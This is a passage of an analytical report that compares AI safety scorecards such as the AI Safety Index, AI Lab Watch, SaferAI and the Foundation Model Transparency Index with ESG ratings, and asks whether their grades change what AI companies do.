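Finance researchers have studied the same problem with far more data. Investors use ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as emissions, labour practices and the make-up of the board. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. A company in one agency's top tenth could be below average at another. Credit ratings, by contrast, have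 a correlation of 0.99, partly because creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the probability of default.

To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories and gave each company a score from each agency in each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings. This let them divide the disagreement among three causes:

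- **Measurement (56%).** Two agencies score the same thing in different ways. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of court cases.
- **Scope (38%).** One agency scores something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- **Weights (6%).** Two agencies disagree about how much each category should count.

The AI schemes seem to agree more than the ESG agencies do. Their ordinary correlations, the kind Berg and colleagues used, are between 0.72 and 0.94 for the five shared companies. But these companies differ greatly in how much safety work they document, which makes it easy to agree on which ones belong at the top and bottom. Agreement is harder among more similar companies. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) compared four agencies' ratings of the 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones index. The highest correlation was about 0.50,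 and several were negative.

Comparing Google DeepMind with Meta best shows which cause of disagreement between AI scorecards matters most. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind 16 points ahead, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Risk assessment accounted for 7.6 points of the AI Lab Watch gap and safety research for another 3.9. SaferAI gives no credit for published research or completed tests, only for the commitments in a company's framework. Stelling and colleagues give much the same explanation for the difference. Meta had the highest risk modelling score of the twelve companies, at 41%, and made more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

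The difference over research is clearly one of scope. The difference over testing is harder to classify, because it is one of scope if promising a test and running one are separate practices, but one of measurement if both are ways of judging a company's risk assessment. Berg and colleagues faced the same choice, and if they had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have counted as scope.

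The index's safety frameworks domain offers a partial check, because it covers the same subject as SaferAI's study and uses the same four dimensions. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69 points in the index overall, but only by a C to a C- in this domain, so narrowing the scope removes over half of the gap. It does much less to reconcile how high the two scorecards' grades are, since Anthropic's framework earned a B- from the index's reviewers and 34% from SaferAI. The index's reviewers read a later version of the framework, but the two results are so far apart that the reviewers and SaferAI must also have used different standards.

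The scorecards therefore probably rank companies differently mainly because of scope, and differ in how high their scores are mainly because of measurement. Both conclusions are tentative, because five companies are too few for the method Berg and colleagues used and the weights that the index's reviewers gave to each indicator are unknown.

A scheme that scores only disclosure, such as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, can give very different results. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index, reports on its website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that OpenAI and Google earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Both are in the top three of the AI Safety Index. The five developers with open weights outscored the eight without them in every domain, though Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were still in the bottom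 half.

### What happens if the weights change

On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in all seven categories, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead. Weighting the categories equally would leave the top three in the same order, though Meta and xAI would tie. SaferAI's ranking of Google DeepMind and Meta is more sensitive to the weights. If risk treatment made up 35% of the total instead of 25%, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta.

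In the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, first place is very secure. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. OpenAI leads in risk assessment, but both companies have a C+ there, so its lead must be less than 0.4 points. Suppose it is almost that large. Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38 then means that it is ahead by an average of about 0.54 points in the other five domains. If w is the weight of risk assessment, the two companies draw level when:

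0.4w = 0.54(1 − w)

That gives a weight of about 57%, compared with 17% now. If OpenAI's lead is smaller, the weight would have to be even higher.

Second, third and fourth place are also fairly stable. By letter grade, OpenAI does at least as well as Google DeepMind in every domain, and Google DeepMind does better than Meta in every domain. Removing any one domain leaves the top four in the same order.

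The order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) could change with almost any adjustment. Their letter grades are the same except in governance, where Alibaba has a D- and Z.ai an F. The letter grades alone would put Alibaba ahead, so Z.ai's lead must come from small differences in the underlying scores. If Alibaba is 0.3 points ahead in governance, raising that domain's weight from 17% to 20% would reverse the order. Much of both companies' lead over xAI comes from the current harms domain. Without it, xAI would be roughly level with them.

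The order in the middle of the table has already changed once. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave five companies scores between 0.98 and 1.17, with xAI fourth and Meta sixth. In the summer edition, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Some of this probably reflects real changes, such as Meta's fuller safety framework. But xAI also did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, so the reviewers had less evidence about it.

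### Shared evidence

Agreement between the schemes is weaker evidence of accuracy because some of them share information. The AI Safety Index takes its safety framework indicators, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI. For existential safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research and adds newer work and more companies. The index's reviewers do all the grading, so they can reject SaferAI's judgements, but they are less likely to notice something SaferAI missed.

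All the schemes also depend on what companies publish. A company that exaggerates how thoroughly it tested a model could gain points in several schemes at once, and the scorers would appear to confirm each other.

The current harms domain relies more on evidence from outside the companies, including benchmark results and incident reports. Anthropic still comes first, with a B-. The order further down is unusual, with Z.ai and Alibaba (both C-) ahead of Meta (D-), although the reviewers had no benchmark results for Meta's flagship model. Anthropic's lead therefore doesn't depend entirely on how well it documents its work, but the order of the weaker companies depends a good deal on the kind of evidence used.

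Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect. A company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with it in others, even after accounting for the company and category. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Something similar could happen in the index if a reviewer's good opinion of a company's research raises the grade they give its governance. Not every reviewer grades every domain, which should limit the effect, but nobody outside the institute can measure it without the individual grades.

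More disclosure might not make the scorecards agree more. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* cites a 2022 finding that ESG agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, especially on outcomes such as emissions. They disagreed less about policies such as climate pledges. AI scorecards may agree partly because there is so little to interpret, and they could diverge as companies publish more about incidents and how well their safeguards work.

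Scorers could agree more by adopting a common method, but that would not make their scores more accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research into better ones. They also find that ESG ratings contain useful information despite the noise, particularly about stock returns. AI scorecards have no comparable outcome to check against, because the catastrophes they mainly cover have not happened.

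### The scorers' own views

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong limits on AI, and some of its indicators reflect this. One gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. These indicators are a small part of the total score. With even weights, raising a company's grade on the statement from F to A would add only 0.07 points. The White House study gives better support for the order of the leaders, because it took its criteria from a government document and also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three.

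**Loss of control.** When AI Lab Watch launched, Dan Hendrycks complained that it was presented as a guide to extreme risks but was mostly about AI systems escaping human control, and that it gave too little weight to biological weapons. The 2025 version still weighted scheming at 21% and misuse at 12%, though Stein-Perlman said openly on the site that he was worried about an existential catastrophe. This focus affected the companies' scores more than their ranking. No company scored above 8% on scheming, so removing that category would have raised Anthropic from 27% to about 34%, Google DeepMind from 21% to 25% and OpenAI from 17% to 22%.

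The schemes may also cover too few present harms. One of the index's reviewers said its current harms domain did not fully represent current harm. The institute agrees that benchmarks and documented incidents leave out much of the harm, such as effects on education and the environment. A scorecard built around those effects might rank the companies differently.

**Disclosure norms.** Most schemes reward companies for publishing their own policies, which is less common in China. SaferAI's study includes no Chinese companies because none had published a framework. The institute tries to correct for this by explaining to its reviewers how China regulates each domain. The reviewers remained critical, and one described leaving existential safety to government guidance as "complete passivity".

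The reviewers have a point, because following the law does not show that a company has a plan for dangers the law doesn't cover. But a company could have sound internal controls that satisfy a regulator but are not visible to foreign reviewers. The results don't suggest a simple bias against Chinese companies, because Mistral, a French company, ranked below all three, and Z.ai, the only Chinese company to answer the survey, ranked highest of the three. Still, the low scores of Alibaba and DeepSeek are weaker evidence of poor safety than the same scores would be for a company that publishes its policies at home.

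### First place and acceptable risk

A ranking compares companies only with each other, so the order would stay the same if every company's safeguards became half as effective. The AI Safety Index also grades companies against a fixed standard, and the leaders do badly by it. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest grade in existential safety, a D+. The reviewers found that these two companies and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

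One reviewer also warned of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Companies could easily use good scores for this kind of marketing.

The company with the best safeguards can pose the greatest danger, because risk also depends on what its models can do. Suppose misuse of one company's model would cause 20 units of harm without safeguards, and the company's safeguards prevent 90% of it. A second company's safeguards prevent only half, but its weaker model could cause just 2 units. The first company deserves the higher score for its safeguards, yet misuse of its model still causes 2 units of harm, compared with 1 for the second company's. None of the schemes has a fixed formula for adjusting a company's overall score to the capability of its models.

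## Do scorecards change what companies do?

A scorecard that weights its criteria in debatable ways could still be worth publishing if it made companies more careful. So far, scorecards have led some companies to disclose more, but no company appears to have said publicly that it delayed a release, withheld a model's weights or strengthened a deployment safeguard because of a score.

### How a grade could influence a company

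Wang and colleagues note that scoring studies differ in how they are meant to improve companies' conduct or public policy. The most obvious way is to embarrass companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after the press revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Bad publicity can therefore change what a company does, but in that case it came from journalists who had found something specific, and a grade such as a C- for governance is much easier to ignore.

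Customers may have more influence. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. In the 2025 edition, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 out of 100, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about them. These findings suggest that business customers value disclosure, though not necessarily that they look up the scores.

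There seems to be no public case of an investor acting on an AI safety grade. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments use grades when they buy AI systems.

A scorecard can also serve as a to-do list for employees who already want their company to do better. Bommasani and colleagues found that large companies often failed to disclose information because lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to agree first. A published list of 100 items with a deadline gives an employee a reason to seek that agreement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that some companies set up internal processes to respond to the index. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He has an interest in saying so, and the article gives no example.

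The last route is through lawmakers. The transparency index's researchers say that policymakers drew on its first edition for the EU AI Act's transparency rules and for a bill in the US Congress. One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is probably the best-documented route, but when a scorecard changes companies through a law, its effect is hard to separate from the law's.

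### Three years of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each required piece of information they disclose about their flagship model. Upstream indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Model indicators cover its abilities, risks and release, and downstream indicators cover how people use it and how the company enforces its rules. Stanford CRFM said at the start that it hoped to encourage developers to share more.

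Two researchers score every indicator independently and settle disagreements by discussion. They then send each company its draft scores, which the company can contest or supplement with more information. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators at this stage, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points.

The index rewards companies for disclosing a practice, regardless of how good the practice is. For example, seven of the 13 companies earned the 2025 point for describing the stages of a model's release. Google described testing a model internally, then with trusted outsiders and then with a small share of users. A company with a hastier process could have earned the same point by describing it.

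| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | The companies for seven developers, the researchers for six |

The indicators stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, so the 21-point rise looks like strong evidence that the index led companies to disclose more. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it likely contributed. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score, or roughly two-thirds of the rise. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed for the first time how much energy it had used to train its model. AI21 Labs released its first model card for its Jurassic-2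 model.

Some of the new points came from companies explaining that an indicator didn't apply to them. Scores on data labour, which covers the people who label or write training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers explained that they used no outside workers for this. This information is useful, but those developers had not changed their labour practices.

The results also suggest that asking companies for a report did more to increase disclosure than grading them had. Six of the developers in the 2024 edition had never been scored before, and they averaged only one point less than the eight that had. If bad scores in 2023 had been the main reason companies disclosed more, the gap should have been larger. The comparison is loose because all 14 had agreed to take part. Developers of open-weight models also tend to disclose more, and they made up three of the six newcomers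 but only three of the other eight. Still, a company that answers 100 questions will reveal things it would not otherwise have thought to publish.

### Why the average fell in 2025

The average then fell by 17 points, but both the indicators and the group of companies had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators were the same as before. The researchers had made some others stricter, so that a company no longer earned a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four scored below average.

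The number of developers that wrote reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025, although the researchers had contacted more companies. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote reports for six important developers that hadn't written their own, and those six scored about half as much as the seven that had.

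The missing reports do not fully explain that gap. Six of the indicators depend on public material, such as published code or terms of use, so writing a report does not raise a company's score on them. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that declined to write reports therefore seem to have been somewhat less open in general.

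The fall looks much smaller when the same companies are compared over time. The average for the nine developers in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by about 6 points. For the seven that wrote their own reports both times, it fell by less than 2 points, even though the indicators were harder. Individual results behind that small change varied widely, with IBM gaining 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

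Some of the losses were real reductions in disclosure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. In 2024 it also described how it enforced its usage rules for GPT-4 through automated detection, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. For its later model o3, OpenAI disclosed little more than that the model could refuse to create an image. It may well have enforced its rules as strictly as before, but outsiders could no longer read how. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and no longer disclosed which behaviours it permitted, restricted or prohibited in the model.

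The researchers connect such losses to the field turning from a research discipline into a commercial market. Companies also have specific reasons to say less. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and Google argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. These pressures evidently mattered more to Meta and OpenAI than a transparency score. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, they fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025.

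The index's best result concerns the security of model weights. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing adequate on this. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 developers disclosed their measures against theft or unauthorised release of the weights. The two studies cover different companies and use different indicators, but the researchers say some companies made new disclosures because of the index, including on a subject that companies often call too sensitive to discuss.

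### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

These are the AI Safety Index's overall grades since its first edition, with the numerical scores for the last three:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | D+ | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
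| Meta | F | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | D- | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Seven companies appear in all of the last three editions. Their average rose from 1.40 to 1.64 and then fell to 1.47, a net gain of 0.07 points after a year of grading.

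More than two-thirds of the rise in December 2025 came from Z.ai and DeepSeek. Z.ai had shared more about its risk assessments. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled, even though it still had no safety framework and didn't answer the survey. The most likely reason is a change in the grading. For that edition, the Future of Life Institute began explaining China's AI regulations to its reviewers, and two new reviewers joined the panel. By the following summer, two other reviewers had left, one more had joined, and DeepSeek had lost most of its gain.

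The institute also changed the indicators. In December 2025 it replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attacks with benchmarks it could rerun on new models. It also added three indicators for signing voluntary commitments and moved lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing. In July 2026 it added serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain.

Google DeepMind skipped the survey in July 2025 and answered it that autumn, yet its grade for information sharing fell from B to C. The company was probably sharing more than before, but the domain now also counted its lobbying and whether it had endorsed a statement against superintelligence. A reader who took the two grades as a trend would have concluded that the company had become more secretive.

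### Who answers the survey

Survey participation is easier to compare, since a company either replies or doesn't:

| Edition | Replies | Companies that replied |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 3 of 7 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 5 of 9 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the third edition, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "for the first time" a "win for transparency". No earlier edition had five participants, but of the five, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not replied in July.

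Tegmark told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in the survey at first, and that taking part "shows that they care". They may care about the grade, since answering the survey earns credit in itself. The institute had also shortened the survey after the first edition, which made it easier to answer. xAI had answered every earlier survey and never scored above a D, but it stopped answering in 2026, so poor grades did not give it a lasting reason to cooperate.

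The survey has still produced information that nobody outside the companies had, such as the timing of OpenAI's external tests. OpenAI's answer let outsiders criticise the company, but it doesn't show that the survey led OpenAI to change its testing.

### What happened to the advice

The Future of Life Institute gives each company recommendations along with its grade, so one simple test is whether companies follow them. In July 2025 it recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish their full whistleblowing policies. By December, Anthropic had shared details through the survey and promised a public version. According to the institute, Anthropic had published its policy by June 2026, and the other three had not.

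This is the clearest case of a company doing what the index recommended. But California passed a law with protections for AI whistleblowers between the July recommendation and Anthropic's reply, so Anthropic had another reason to work on its policy that autumn. Tegmark also sees progress at Google, and cited its openness about its whistleblower policy when Kulp (2025) interviewed him for *It's 'kind of jarring'*.

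The institute's advice on frameworks had mixed results. It told xAI to improve its draft, and xAI published a finished framework in August 2025. It also told Z.ai and DeepSeek to publish one, but they still had none in June 2026.

In December 2025 the institute urged Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". Meta then moved from an open-weight flagship to a hosted one, Muse Spark. The move fits the recommendation, but nothing public connects it to the index. Meta had announced a new superintelligence effort months before the recommendation, and a company that spends heavily on a model has commercial reasons not to give it away.

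Praise doesn't seem to keep companies from dropping good practices either. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for being the only company to run a human uplift trial on biological risks and for not training on its users' data. By December, Anthropic had no such trial for its latest flagship model and had begun training on user interactions by default. It still ranked first, and its overall score rose by 0.03 points.

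### How companies answer bad grades

Mistral came last in July 2026 and disputed the method. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, and said, "Open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power". The objection is partly fair for the indicator on fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework, which a company can write whether or not it releases weights.

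Companies responded similarly to the transparency index. In 2025, Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators: the information was proprietary, and keeping it private protected its competitive advantage. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose 33 items. In earlier years companies often left such items blank, so the index at least got them to state what they were withholding and sometimes why.

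A company can also avoid a bad grade by refusing to take part. Microsoft wrote a report for the transparency index in 2024 but declined to in 2025, and the researchers then left it out. A scorer can prevent this by grading important companies even if they don't take part, as the AI Safety Index does, but it then has less evidence about the companies that refuse.

### The law as a rival explanation

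Some companies were improving their published policies just as governments began to require them. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and regulators gained the power to impose penalties a year later. Companies can comply by following the EU's code of practice. In the United States, three states have passed laws that overlap with what the scorecards reward:

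| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 |

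The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and terms of the first two, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives those of the third.

The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. All five are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. The four companies without a framework are Chinese or French. Grades alone would not produce this division, because the institute had also urged companies among these four to publish frameworks.

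The legal explanation fits Mistral particularly well. Mistral signed the EU code, which requires a company to give its framework to the EU's AI Office but not to publish it. A company that did only what the law required could therefore satisfy the regulator and still fail the index.

The law is only part of the explanation, though. Several American companies published frameworks before SB 53 existed, many of them to meet the deadline they had accepted at the Seoul summit. The transparency index reports that companies that had signed the EU code scored 11 points higher than those that hadn't, but says the code probably didn't cause this, because it appeared when work on the index was half finished. The index does say that the code influenced what companies write about. Google added harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk, to its framework.

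New laws will make the effect of scorecards harder to detect. If a developer hires an independent auditor in 2028, the Illinois law will be the obvious reason. A scorecard might have contributed to a hire in 2026 or 2027, but the company could also be preparing early for the law. The effect of scorecards should be easier to detect in practices that no law requires, such as bug bounties for jailbreaks or tests by outsiders before internal use.

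### Evidence from other industries

The evidence on ratings is better in industries with more companies and better data. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred firms and the environmental ratings that the agency KLD sold to socially responsible investors. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many firms received their first rating for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Firms that received poor ratings then improved their environmental performance more than firms with better ratings or none.

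The researchers measured performance by toxic emissions, which American firms had to report to the government, so a firm couldn't appear to improve just by writing a better policy. The effect came mainly from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms that had cheap ways to improve. If AI is similar, grades will have the most effect on inexpensive measures, such as publishing a document, and new laws may make companies more responsive to grades.

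An example from AI has a similar design. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, an audit of face recognition systems found that products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii made more errors for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested those three companies' products and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The three audited companies had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the gaps for Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those the first audit had found. Five companies is a small sample, but the two unaudited ones provide a comparison that the safety scorecards lack. The audit also measured the products themselves, so a company had to fix its software to do better.

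Interviews can help show whether a scorecard influenced companies when numbers can't. Kogen (2022) studied an index that ranked 26 technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. No one seems to have done a similar study of an AI safety scorecard.

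Rankings can also lead organisations to raise their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) draws on interviews with people at American law schools about the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. Schools took the rankings very seriously, even when their staff thought them misleading. They moved money to things the formula rewarded, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates, or admitted weaker applicants to part-time programmes, where the ranking did not count their scores.

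Law schools had a strong reason to do this because applicants used the rankings to choose between them. AI companies probably have much less to gain from a safety grade now, which limits both the good and the harm a scorecard can do. If governments or large customers start to rely on the grades, companies will have more reason both to improve their safety and to game the measure.

### What gaming would look like

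A company games a scorecard when it raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Publishing an accurate account of existing safeguards is gaming if the score is meant to measure safety, but not if it is meant to measure openness. IBM earned 95 points in the 2025 transparency index with answers that closely followed the researchers' examples, which is what the researchers wanted, provided the answers are true.

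Companies could game some of the transparency index's rules. Since 2025, a company can earn a point for information it doesn't have if it names the outside party that does. It can generally earn the point even if a contract forbids it to disclose the information. The rule is fair to a small developer that rents its computers, but a company could also gain points by agreeing to a confidentiality clause. IBM scored 80% on usage data and Writer 100%, though both said they lacked important information about how customers use their models.

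Companies select their flagship model for the transparency index in consultation with the researchers, so a company might also try to put forward a well-documented model instead of a more powerful one.

For deployment, the greatest danger is probably that companies train their models just to pass the tests. A developer could train its model on requests much like those in the AI Safety Index's public benchmarks until it refuses nearly all of them, and the model might still help someone who phrases the request differently. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. The 2025 transparency index has an indicator for how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests of its abilities, and none of the 13 companies earned the point.

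### A study that could isolate the effect

Randomly choosing which companies to grade would be the cleanest experiment, but there are too few frontier developers. With nine companies, a single scandal or change of chief executive could decide the result.

Randomising the practices would work better. Suppose a scorer lists 40 deployment practices that no law requires and sorts them into 20 pairs of similar difficulty. A coin toss decides which practice in each pair goes on the public scorecard, and the scorer privately records how companies do on the other. Assessors who don't know which is which check all 40 at the start and again a year later. The estimated effect is then

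E = (P₁ − P₀) − (U₁ − U₀)

P is the share of published practices that companies follow, U is the share of unpublished practices that they follow, and 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the year. If P rises from 30% to 45% and U from 30% to 38%, the scorecard's estimated effect is 15 − 8, or 7 percentage points. Laws, press coverage and competition would affect both halves of the list about equally, so the subtraction removes most of their influence.

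The estimate could still be wrong. A company might move staff from an unpublished practice to a published one, which would make the scorecard look more useful than it was. A company that took the scorecard seriously might also improve on both published and unpublished practices, which would make the effect look smaller. The scorer would also have to keep half of the criteria secret for a year, and companies could reasonably object.

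The assessors would also need evidence that doesn't depend on what companies choose to publish, or they would only confirm that scorecards increase disclosure. For hosted models, they could open ordinary customer accounts and try a new set of disguised harmful requests at the start of the year and another at the end. If companies blocked more of the misuse that the scorecard covered but no more of the misuse it left out, that would be good evidence that grades had improved a deployment safeguard.
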